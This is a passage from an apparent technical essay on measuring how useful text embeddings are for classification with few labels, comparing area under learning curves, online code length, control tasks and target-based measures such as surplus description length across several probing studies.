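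| Wiki Toxic | 0.32 / 0.66 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.18 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.68 |
| Civil Comments | 0.11 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.26 / 0.70 |

With the linear classifier, BERT embeddings have a larger ALC than n-grams on all four tasks, by 0.09 to 0.21. When the classifier is trained on all the labels, this lead disappears on IMDb, shrinks to 0.05 on Sentiment140, and reverses on the two toxicity tasks. On Wiki Toxic, the embeddings have an ALC of 0.50 against 0.32 for n-grams, but with all labels they score 0.61 against 0.66. On Civil Comments, they are 0.21 ahead in ALC but 0.03 behind with all labels.

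Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that the early lead arises because pre-training places related words near each other, so a probe that has learned from one insult can recognise another that was absent from its training set. An n-gram classifier has a separate weight for each word and phrase, so it cannot learn the weight of an insult that is missing from its training set. About 9% of the comments in Wiki Toxic are toxic, so a hundred labelled comments include only about nine toxic ones, and most insults in the test set will be new.

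The late reversal probably has the same cause. The full training set contains most of the common insults, so the n-gram classifier's separate weight for each becomes an advantage. The probe still uses only 768 numbers per comment, each averaged over the comment's tokens. Comments average 78 tokens, so a single rude word may have little effect on the embedding.

The curves for Wiki Toxic probably cross somewhere above 1,000 labels, where the study measured only the final point. On a linear axis extended to 150,000 labels, the original range would take up less than 1% of the width. The ALC would be close to the full-data score and might well favour the n-grams. The published ALC is still the right one for a forum with a few hundred labels, but it would mislead a platform with a large archive of moderation decisions.

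### Fine-tuning in the same study

The last column of the table lets us compare probing with fine-tuning at matched budgets. Fine-tuning has a higher ALC by 0.03 on IMDb and 0.01 on Wiki Toxic, ties on Sentiment140, and is lower by 0.06 on Civil Comments. With all labels, it leads by 0.04 on IMDb, 0.07 on Wiki Toxic and 0.13 on Civil Comments, and still ties on Sentiment140. Civil Comments is thus another case where the method that does better at low budgets does worse with all labels. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that the linear probe seemed to beat fine-tuning at the smallest budgets, so some of the other pairs of curves may cross within the budget range.

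They conclude that pre-training matters far more than the choice of classifier when labels are scarce, and recommend trying a simple classifier on frozen embeddings before fine-tuning. Computing each point on BERT's learning curves took an average of 27 minutes on a data-centre GPU, and the whole set took 177 hours.

The evidence that pre-training matters is strong. Without it, the full network barely beat guessing on IMDb even with all the labels, and with few labels it was close to chance on three of the four tasks. The evidence against fine-tuning is weaker because the fine-tuning runs were short. They made at most ten passes over the training set, in batches of 50 for the toxicity tasks, so a hundred comments gave at most twenty weight updates. Longer training on the same labels might therefore have reduced fine-tuning's deficit on Civil Comments.

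### Giving small budgets more weight

Some experimenters give small budgets more weight in the summary. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa models on eight reasoning tasks, such as choosing "younger" or "older" to complete a sentence comparing two ages. For six tasks they kept the embeddings fixed and trained only the model's output head, a small pre-trained network. For the other two they fine-tuned the entire model. Their learning curves usually ran from 62 to 4,000 examples, and they summarised each with a weighted score (WS). The table compares the WS weights with those of a trapezoid ALC over the same budgets.

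| Examples | 62 | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WS | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| ALC, logarithmic axis | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ALC, linear axis | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The three smallest budgets receive 60% of the weight in WS, about 42% in a logarithmic ALC and 8% in a linear ALC. Talmor and colleagues weighted WS toward the smallest budgets because they wanted to measure what a model had encoded before the extra training, and reasoned that performance after very little training reflects this best.

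Talmor and colleagues also reported the highest accuracy on each curve, and their results show why both figures are useful. On the age task, the large version of RoBERTa and a version of BERT pre-trained by masking whole words both reached 100%, but their WS was 98 and 82. Before any training on the task, RoBERTa was right 98% of the time and BERT 70%. The maximum alone would have hidden this difference. The pattern was reversed on a task that asked for an object with two given properties, where the large versions of RoBERTa and BERT had almost the same WS, 49 and 48, but their maxima were 87% and 75%. This was one of the two tasks with full fine-tuning, so much of the later gains may come from changes in the models themselves.

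The 2011 Unsupervised and Transfer Learning Challenge had already used a logarithmic axis for much the same purpose. *Analysis of the IJCNN 2011 UTL challenge* (Guyon, Dror and colleagues, 2012) describes how 76 participants competed to produce the best representations of five datasets: Arabic manuscripts, video, photographs, forest records and news articles. The participants did not know which classification tasks the organisers would use. The organisers trained a linear classifier on each submitted representation, using labels they had withheld, and tested it on other examples. This procedure is very close to low-annotation probing, apart from the source of the vectors.

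The number of training examples, m, ran from 1 to 64. Mesnil, Dauphin and colleagues (2012), whose team won the second phase, give the range as 1 to 64 per class in *Unsupervised and Transfer Learning Challenge*. The organisers plotted performance against log₂ m to emphasise small training sets. The range from 1 to 8 examples takes up half the width of this axis, compared with 11% of a linear one. The organisers' classifier used a Hebbian rule, which sets each weight according to how strongly a feature is associated with the label. After the contest, Guyon and colleagues tried other linear classifiers on the top entries and found no improvement, which suggests that the results did not depend much on this unusual choice of probe.

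Their performance measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. They then rescaled the area under the learning curve:

normalised ALC = (ALC − A_rand) / (A_max − A_rand)

A_rand is the expected ALC of random predictions and A_max is the ALC of perfect ones. A normalised ALC of 0 therefore corresponds to random predictions and 1 to perfect ones. The winner of the first phase scored 0.85 on the news articles and 0.22 on the manuscripts, equivalent to average AUCs of about 0.92 and 0.61.

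Not every study normalises the ALC with this formula. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied active learning, in which a classifier chooses the texts that annotators label next. They fine-tuned models to detect anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments, starting with 30 labels and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. They divided the ALC by the number of rounds, which is equivalent to dividing by the range of labels because the rounds were equal in size. This does not correct for chance, so their normalised ALCs are on a different scale from those in the 2011 challenge.

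### Why areas from different tasks are not comparable

An ALC has the same units as the score used to plot the learning curve. BERT embeddings beat n-grams by 0.09 on IMDb and by 0.21 on Civil Comments, but one figure is a difference in accuracy and the other a difference in F1, so they don't show that pre-training helped more than twice as much with toxicity as with film reviews. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn in a footnote that, for this reason, comparisons across datasets are not always possible.

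Subtracting the chance level works well for AUC, where random ranking scores 0.5 on any dataset. F1 has no fixed chance level, because the score from random guessing depends on how many comments are flagged. On Civil Comments, a filter that flags each comment on a coin toss has an F1 of 0.14, one that flags a random 8% of comments has 0.08, and one that flags everything has 0.15. The n-gram classifier's ALC of 0.11 is below the coin-toss score, but the classifier may still have learned something, since its F1 could be low only because it flags few comments.

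The top of the scale is uncertain too. The formula from the 2011 challenge assumes that perfect predictions are possible, but people often disagree about labels such as toxicity. When Hakimi and colleagues asked an expert to relabel 120 of their test comments, the expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88%. A classifier with the same rate of agreement might be as good as a careful human reader, but it would still score well below the maximum on the normalised scale.

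Even with the same metric and chance level, areas depend on the difficulty of the task. IMDb and Sentiment140 are both balanced sentiment tasks scored by accuracy, but the embeddings' lead over n-grams is 0.09 on IMDb and 0.21 on Sentiment140. IMDb reviews average 313 tokens and Sentiment140 tweets average 23, so an n-gram classifier has many more words to use in a review. The difference between the two leads could reflect text length as much as any property of BERT.

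Averaging areas over tasks has the same problems. In 2023, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues averaged the ALCs from two accuracy tasks and two F1 tasks. Mean-pooled GloVe word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context, averaged 0.57, and BERT's CLS token averaged 0.56. To two decimals, the two embeddings tied on three of the tasks, so the difference came from Civil Comments, where GloVe led by 0.26 to 0.23. Mean-pooled BERT had the highest ALC on every task, so its first place in the average is more reliable.

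The organisers of the 2011 challenge ranked the participants on each dataset by ALC and chose the winner by average rank. Averaging the areas instead would have changed the winner of the first phase. The winning team, AIO, came first on three datasets and sixth on two, for an average rank of 3.0, while the runner-up, 1055A, had an average rank of 3.4. But the published normalised areas average 0.544 for AIO and 0.566 for 1055A, which puts AIO last among the top four teams. AIO led by only 0.003 on the news articles and trailed 1055A by 0.126 on the forest records. Ranks ignore the size of such margins, while average areas depend most on the datasets where the entries differ widely. With only five datasets, it seems better to print all five results than to rely on either summary.

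### What to report beside the area

An ALC is reproducible only if the report gives the budgets, the axis, the divisor and the underlying score. For F1, readers also need the share of the target class in the test set and the score of a simple guessing rule. If the experimenters rescaled the area, they should report the original too.

The scores at every budget belong in a table with their error bars, at least in an appendix, so that readers who care about other budgets can calculate their own average. A table takes up little space and gives more precise values than a plot. If two curves cross, the main text should give the approximate budget at which they do. If more labelled data exist, one extra training run per embedding, using all of them, can reveal a reversal like the one on Wiki Toxic.

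For the invented example, the main text might read: "Over 100 to 800 labels on a linear axis, B has an ALC of 0.771 and A has an ALC of 0.754. A leads by 0.10 at 100 labels, the curves cross at about 300, and B leads by 0.07 at 800." The forum's moderators could choose between A and B from those two sentences. If they needed a fixed accuracy, say 80%, they could also see from the table that A never reaches it in this range and that B reaches it somewhere between 400 and 800 labels.

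## Reading the curve as a code length

If a learning curve plots log loss instead of accuracy or F1, the area under it is roughly the online code length, which is the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. Researchers began to use code length for probing because probes had almost the same accuracy on untrained networks as on trained ones, and on random labels as on real ones.

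### Sending labels to someone who has the comments

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the embeddings of 800 forum comments, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If she uses no information about the comments, each label takes one bit, say 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. With K classes, each label takes log₂ K bits.

A shared probe can reduce the number of bits Alice sends. If the probe assigns probability p to the correct label, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits. This follows from Kraft's inequality, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses to connect codes with probabilities. In a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, so making some codewords short requires others to be long. Conversely, any probability distribution gives a code with lengths of −log₂ p,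 to within one bit per message. Alice can make this rounding negligible by treating a block of labels as one message. A label with probability 0.88 takes 0.18 bits, and one with probability 0.12 takes 3.06 bits. These lengths are the probe's log losses in nats, divided by ln 2.

Bob has no labels from which to train the probe. Alice could send him the weights first, but a probe on BERT has 769 weights. Even at eight bits each, they would take over 6,000 bits, far more than the 800 she is trying to reduce. The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed. Alice sends a first block of labels uncompressed. They each train a probe on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the second block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the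 labels. Bob always gets the same weights as Alice, so she never has to send them.

If the blocks end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the online code length is

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σᵢ Σⱼ −log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and j runs over the labels in block i + 1. Here is an invented example for the 800 comments:

| Labels sent | Labels used to train the probe | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
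|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | none | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 201 to 400 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401 to 800 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 |

The total is 500 bits, compared with 800 without learning. Some studies report the ratio of the two, here 1.6, as a compression score. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this score to compare datasets of different sizes. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the share of bits saved, here 37.5%.

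Bob has to use the same penalty λ as Alice. If they choose it by cross-validation on the labels already sent, the message needs no extra bits. Alice could also try 100 agreed values on the full dataset and tell Bob which was best, which would add only about 7 bits.

### From bits to an area

Divide the bits for a block by the number of labels in it, and the result is the average log loss of a probe on comments it did not train on. Apart from sampling noise, this is a point on the log-loss learning curve. Writing ℓ(t) for the expected loss with t training labels gives

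L ≈ t₁ log₂ K + Σᵢ (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) × ℓ(tᵢ)

Each term in the sum is the area of a rectangle as wide as the block and as high as the loss at its start. Together the rectangles form a staircase, which follows the curve exactly when each block is one label. With larger blocks, the staircase lies above a falling curve because Alice keeps using the old probe until the block ends. In the example, the last three blocks take 400 bits. If the loss at 800 labels were 0.46, the trapezoid rule would give an area of 372 bits over the same range. Smaller blocks would bring the two figures closer but require more training runs.

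The Barcelona design suits this calculation because its nested training sets are the ones Alice and Bob would have. To estimate the expected code length for 1,000 labels, an experimenter can multiply each probe's test log loss, in bits, by 100, add up the results for budgets of 100 to 900, and add 100 log₂ K for the first hundred labels. The probe trained on all 1,000 labels is not used, because Alice has none left to send. The total for any single run depends on the order of the comments, so both embeddings should get the same order. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026), which uses an online code to compare accounts of a model's internal workings, also fixes the order of the blocks.

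A bit saved on the 700th label counts as much as one saved on the 150th, so the code length weights budgets like an ALC on a linear axis. In the example, two thirds of the 300 bits saved come from the last block. An embedding can therefore give a short code without being good at very small budgets, and the ranking of two embeddings can depend on the size of the dataset.

When classes are rare, comparing with a uniform code overstates how much the embeddings help. If 8% of comments are toxic, a classifier that gives every comment a probability of 0.08 needs only 0.40 bits per label. It compresses the labels by a factor of 2.5 without using the embeddings. A code based on class frequencies is a better baseline. The average saving below that baseline cannot exceed the mutual information between the embedding and the label, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the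 other. Two embeddings with equal mutual information can still have different code lengths, because the code length also includes extra bits for what the probe has not yet learned.

### Equal accuracy, different code length

The area under an accuracy curve would not give this number, even after rescaling, because accuracy ignores how confident the probe is. Suppose two probes each label 80 of the same 100 comments correctly. The first always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.8, and the second always gives it 0.99. The first probe's code takes 72 bits, including 46 for its 20 mistakes. The second takes 134 bits, because each mistake takes 6.6 bits. Alice would use fewer bits if she sent the labels without the second probe.

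Underconfident predictions also lengthen the code. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a vision-language model picked the right answer out of four 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Yet its log loss was 1.307, slightly worse than the 1.267 from always predicting the overall frequencies of the answers. The paper attributes this to predictions that were good but uncertain. Code length alone would suggest that the embedding contains nothing useful about the answer.

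Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Moderators who remove every flagged comment need accuracy at one threshold. If they remove the clear cases and read the doubtful ones themselves, they also need sensible probabilities, so log loss is the more relevant score. An experimenter who reports a code length should also report the accuracy, so readers can tell whether a long code comes from wrong labels or from poor probabilities.

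### High scores on untrained networks

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probed LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were common before transformers. One task was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The paper trained probes on 1%, 10% and all of the tagged sentences, and included a network with random weights as a baseline. The table shows accuracy for the first layers of a language model trained on 63 million sentences and of the random-weight network, and for a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

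| Probe training data | 100% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language model | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Untrained network | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

With all the data, pre-training seems to add only 2.9 points. With 1% of the data, the difference is 20.3 points, and the untrained network falls below the simple rule. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags, the gap between the two networks also widened, from about 8 points to about 22.

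An untrained network can do so well because random weights still mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Different combinations of words produce different vectors, and a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a vector. Probes did better on the untrained network's vectors than on any trained network's, so pre-training made neighbouring words harder to identify even though it made the grammar easier to learn.

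Two of their learning curves also cross. With all the training data, the untrained network's first layer scored 93.8, while the first layer of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, scored 91.8. With 1% of the data, the autoencoder led by 80.1 to 74.5. An experimenter who used only the full training set would have concluded that this kind of pre-training was worse than none.

### Control tasks

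In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained model and randomised the labels. In their control task, each distinct word gets one random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "The" might always be tagged as a verb, and "run" as a comma. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

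A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. On a second task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the neural probe scored 92.3% with real labels and 93.0% with random ones.

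Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised the neural probe's selectivity on tagging to 16.6 and left its accuracy at 97.2%. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on tagging, which suggests that probes need fewer examples to learn real parts of speech than random tags. On the dependency task, training on fewer sentences greatly reduced accuracy on the real labels. These results favour linear probes, but the linear probe also memorised a great deal, since it got 71.2% on random tags.

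Selectivity can also distinguish embeddings whose probes have similar accuracy. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version of the network, but their selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6, respectively. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity.

However, selectivity depends on the embedding as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe built from a prompted language model got 74.48% on the control task, which contradicted the paper's other evidence that this probe was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that an embedding contributes nothing when labels are random. The control tags depend on word identity, which is easier to recover from some embeddings than others. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, for example, the same kind of linear probe gets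 75.7% on the control task with the untrained network, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second.

The control task would need a different design for the forum because most comments appear only once, whereas words recur. If an experimenter gives every comment its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new comments, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The control in *Cosine Misleads*, which gives each question a random answer, seems to have this weakness. A more useful control would give each author a random label, to test how well a probe could do by recognising who wrote a comment.

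*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether copying a vector from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they must have used something besides position.

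### Code length on ELMo

Zhang and Bowman had to reduce the training data to reveal a clear difference, and Hewitt and Liang had to adjust the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov argue that code length makes this search for settings unnecessary. Minimum description length is the principle that the best account of data is the one that allows the shortest total message, including the description of the model. An online code includes the model's description indirectly, through the early labels, which take more bits to encode.

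They repeated the tagging experiment on ELMo using a neural probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a type that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. Each cell shows the result for real tags, followed by the result for random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code length, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
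| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take 75% more bits to send. A word's vector at this layer is the same in every sentence, and so is its random tag, so a probe that has memorised the vocabulary can get nearly every random tag right. Real tags depend on context ("run" can be a noun or a verb), which limits accuracy. But a probe that has learned roughly where the vectors for nouns lie can also tag nouns it has never seen, whereas it must learn each word's random tag separately. Accuracy measures how well the probe does in the end, while code length also reflects how many labels it needed to get there. This is a fairer conclusion than Voita and Titov's, which is that accuracy is wrong here and code length is right.

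Voita and Titov then varied the probe, using one or two hidden layers and five layer sizes from 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten settings. The online code was shorter for the real tags in all ten, at 163 to 173 kilobits compared with 275 to 438 for the random tags. Code length also ranked layers 1 and 2 more consistently than accuracy did, since their order by accuracy changed with the random seed.

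As a check, they also computed a variational code, in which Alice does send the weights, but only as precisely as the task requires. At layer 0, the code lengths were similar to the earlier ones, at 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random tags. Training with this code also removes unneeded units from the probe. For the real tags, 33 and 49 units remained in the two hidden layers, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags. The real task was therefore simpler in that it needed both fewer examples and a smaller probe.

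Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. The trained first layer gave a shorter online code on all seven tasks, including part of speech (192 kilobits against 294) and naming the type of a phrase (570 against 1,081). This comparison is weaker evidence for preferring code length, because the trained model was also more accurate on every task. On one task, the random version made almost twice as many errors, with an accuracy of 95.7% against 97.8%. Over the seven tasks, its error rate was 1.25 to 1.95 times the trained version's, and its code was 1.27 to 1.90 times as long. Reporting errors instead of accuracy would have shown most of the difference.

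These experiments are good evidence that accounting for how hard a probe is to learn can expose memorisation, but they do not test whether a linear probe with a few hundred labels would rank embeddings the same way. All the probes were nonlinear, and most of the datasets were very large. The control-task experiment had 950,028 labelled words. Alice sends the first 0.1% of them, about 950, without compression, and that block covers nearly the whole low-annotation range of 100 to 1,000 labels. The other experiments had up to 2.07 million labels. The closest to the forum's situation was a task of classifying the relation between two phrases, with 6,851 labels, where the code took 8.8 kilobits for the trained model and 11.8 for the random one. Even there, probes trained on more than 1,700 labels encoded three quarters of the data.

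The reported code lengths leave out the development set of 40,117 labelled words that the standard training procedure used to decide when to stop. Bob would need those labels too, and sending them uncompressed would take over 200 kilobits, more than the whole code for the real tags at layer 0. Both tasks used the development set in the same way, so the comparison between them is still reasonable, but the absolute lengths are too short.

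### Recent uses

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used code length to follow language models through pre-training. They studied five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. They measured the variational code length of a linear probe and divided it by the code length for the same model before training. On seven language tasks, this ratio began to fall after about 1,000 training steps and settled by about 10,000, although training continued to step 143,000. The final ratios were similar across sizes for grammatical tasks. For tasks that depend more on meaning, such as sentiment, models above 100 million parameters had ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower than the smaller models.

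An untrained baseline matters for individual layers too. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measured online code lengths for a person's gender in 396,347 short biographies. It probed every layer of several models, including BERT, RoBERTa and Jina, a family of embedding models common in document search. Compression was highest at the last layer of each model, but in a layer shortly before it, the same architecture with random weights allowed better compression than the trained model. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that the models first suppress gender and then reconstruct it. Since later layers cannot add information, gender must still have been present in between, but in a form harder for the probe to learn or in parts of the layer that the probe did not use.

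*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applied control tasks to larger models, using snapshots of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B from different stages of pre-training. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy at identifying a word's dictionary form fell during training, but selectivity rose. Without the control, the fall in accuracy would look like a simple loss of information about words.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) extend online coding to fine-tuning, where the whole model can change as Alice and Bob proceed. They subtract from the code length the bits the final model would need for the same number of new labels. The difference is the excess, the extra bits needed because the model was still learning. In the forum example, a probe with a final loss of 0.46 would need 368 bits for 800 new labels, so the excess is 132 of the original 500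 bits. With random labels the excess is close to zero, because there is nothing to learn and the final model needs as many bits per label as the first.

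## Counting the labels needed to reach a fixed target

Accuracy at 100 labels, an ALC over 100 to 1,000 labels and the code length of 800 labels all depend on an amount of data that the experimenter fixes in advance. An experimenter can instead fix how well the probe has to perform and count the labels needed to get there. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) argue for this approach in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* and show how it relates to the older measures.

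### One plot for all the measures

They start from the log-loss learning curve, which they call the loss-data curve. It shows L(n), the expected log loss of a probe trained on n labels. A vertical line at one value of n gives the probe's performance at that budget. The area under the curve from 0 to n is the expected online code length.

As n grows, the curve approaches a limit. If the probe is flexible enough to learn the true relation between embedding and label, this limit is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the embedding is known, and subtracting it from the initial uncertainty gives the mutual information. A linear probe usually levels off higher, because it can use only what a flat boundary can separate. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) shows that under certain conditions a restricted probe converges to V-information,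 which is the same difference calculated with the best predictor the restriction allows.

Whitney and colleagues object that performance at n and code length up to n can both rank embeddings differently when n changes. Both measures also rank embeddings even when n is too small for any of them to give a usable classifier.

### The parity example

Whitney and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial task. Each input x is a string of d random bits, and a hidden string s marks some of the positions. The label is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the marked positions, and 0 otherwise:

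y = ⟨x, s⟩ mod 2

If s = 101, only the first and third positions count, so the input 110 has label 1 and the input 111 has label 0. One candidate embedding is a single bit, a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α. The other is x itself.

The noisy copy is useful after very few labels. A probe that repeats the bit is right with probability 1 − α, and more labels cannot improve on this. With the raw bits, each labelled example gives one linear equation in the d unknown bits of s. Once the probe has d independent equations, it can solve for s by Gaussian elimination and make no further mistakes.

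Before that point, a probe on the raw bits is barely more accurate than chance. With k independent examples, it can predict a new label only if the new input is a sum (mod 2) of inputs it has already seen, which is true of a fraction 2^(k−d) of inputs. With d = 100 and k = 90, this is about one input in a thousand, so accuracy is 50.05%. Accuracy then rises quickly, because the probability that n random examples fail to include d independent ones is less than 2^(d−n). For d = 100, this probability is below 0.1% after 110 examples.

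Suppose α is 0.1. The noisy copy then gives 90% accuracy throughout, so it is much more accurate than the raw bits at 90 labels and less accurate at 110. The ranking by code length changes later. With the raw bits, a label takes one bit to send if the probe cannot predict it and none if it can, so the whole message never exceeds 100 bits. With the noisy copy, every label takes 0.47 bits, ignoring the few labels needed to learn the error rate, so its message reaches 100 bits at about 213 labels. Between roughly 102 and 213 labels, accuracy favours the raw bits while code length still favours the noisy copy.

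The example requires a learning method that can solve parity problems. If s marks two or more positions, no single bit of x is correlated with the label, and logistic regression on the raw bits would stay at chance however many labels it had. With the linear probe used in low-annotation probing, the noisy copy would do better at any number of labels.

Reversals occur with linear probes on real text, as with BERT embeddings and n-grams on Wiki Toxic, but some are too small to trust. In *Analyzing Text Representations under Tight Annotation Budgets* (González-Gutiérrez, Primadhanty and colleagues, 2022), a bag of words overtook BERT embeddings on Sentiment140, by 0.81 to 0.80, when the classifiers had all the labels. In the same group's 2024 study, the embeddings stayed ahead.

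### Two measures with a target

Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that start from a target loss, ε. Epsilon sample complexity is the smallest label budget at which the expected loss reaches the target:

εSC = min{ n : L(n) ≤ ε }

On the plot, it is the point where the curve meets a horizontal line at height ε. Surplus description length (SDL) is the area between the curve and that line:

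SDL = Σᵢ [L(i) − ε]₊

where [c]₊ equals c if c is positive and 0 otherwise. In terms of Alice and Bob, SDL is the number of extra bits Alice sends because her probe is not yet as good as a fixed predictor with loss ε.

In the invented forum example from the previous section, the log loss was 1.0 bits with no labels, 0.8 with 100, 0.6 with 200 and 0.5 with 400. If the target is 0.55 bits, the sample complexity is between 200 and 400 labels. The first 100 labels add 100 × 0.45 bits to the SDL, the next 100 add 100 × 0.25, and the 200 after that add 200 × 0.05, for a total of 80 bits. If Alice had 8,000 comments to send instead of 800, the code length would increase, but the sample complexity and SDL would stay the same as long as the loss stayed below the target.

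If the target is 0.4 bits, the labels run out before the probe reaches it, since the loss at 800 labels is still 0.46. The experimenter can report only that the sample complexity is above 800 and that the SDL exceeds the surplus accumulated so far. Whitney and colleagues calculate that surplus from the loss at the start of each block, which gives 180 bits here. This overestimates the area, as the online code does, so 180 is not a guaranteed lower bound. Using the loss at the end of each block gives 104 bits, which is a valid lower bound if the curve never rises.

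To estimate sample complexity, they test ten evenly spaced budgets, find the first that meets the target, and repeat the search in the gap just before it. For SDL they measure the loss at 10 to 20 budgets, spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis. They also prove a bound on the error of an SDL estimate that uses every budget up to M. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

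M √( ln(2M/δ) / 2K )

where K is the number of independent datasets, each with a single test example. This is a very cautious bound. With M = 1,000 and 95% confidence, keeping the error below 50 would take about 2,100 datasets of 1,001 examples each, or over two million labels. In their experiments, Whitney and colleagues instead drew repeated samples from one dataset, as most probing studies do.

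### Results on digits and parts of speech

The first test of the measures used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and a neural probe with two hidden layers, with eight repetitions per budget. The three embeddings were the last hidden layer of an image network trained on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), the raw pixels, and the output of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each digit to eight numbers. The target was a loss of 0.1 nats, equivalent to giving the correct digit a probability of about 0.90. Lower values are better in every row.

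| Labels | Measure | CIFAR network | Pixels | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Log loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Code length | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| 60 | SDL | > 117 | > 141 | > 88 |
| 60 | Sample complexity | > 60 | > 60 | > 60 |
| 31,936 | Log loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Code length | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| 31,936 | SDL | 261 | 1,837 | > 1,705 |
| 31,936 | Sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | > 31,936 |

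With 60 labels, the VAE scores best on both log loss and code length. With 31,936, the CIFAR network scores best on both, and the VAE scores worst on log loss. The VAE's eight numbers are probably easy to learn from but leave out details that the probe could use once it had more data. At 60 labels, the two target-based measures give only lower bounds, which is correct because no embedding has reached the target.

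The VAE's 1,705 is a lower bound and its surplus is still growing, so it isn't necessarily better than the 1,837 for pixels. If the VAE's loss stayed at its current 0.13, its surplus would pass 1,837 after roughly 4,400 more labels.

The sample complexities are also imprecise, because each is the first tested budget that met the target. Each budget was about 1.57 times the one before, so the true figure is between about 2,170 and 3,395 labels for the CIFAR network and between about 20,400 and 31,936 for pixels. Even so, the CIFAR network needs between 6 and 15 times fewer labels than pixels.

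The second experiment used ELMo and the part-of-speech task from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, again with a neural probe and a target of 0.1.

| Labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Log loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Code length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 461 | SDL | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
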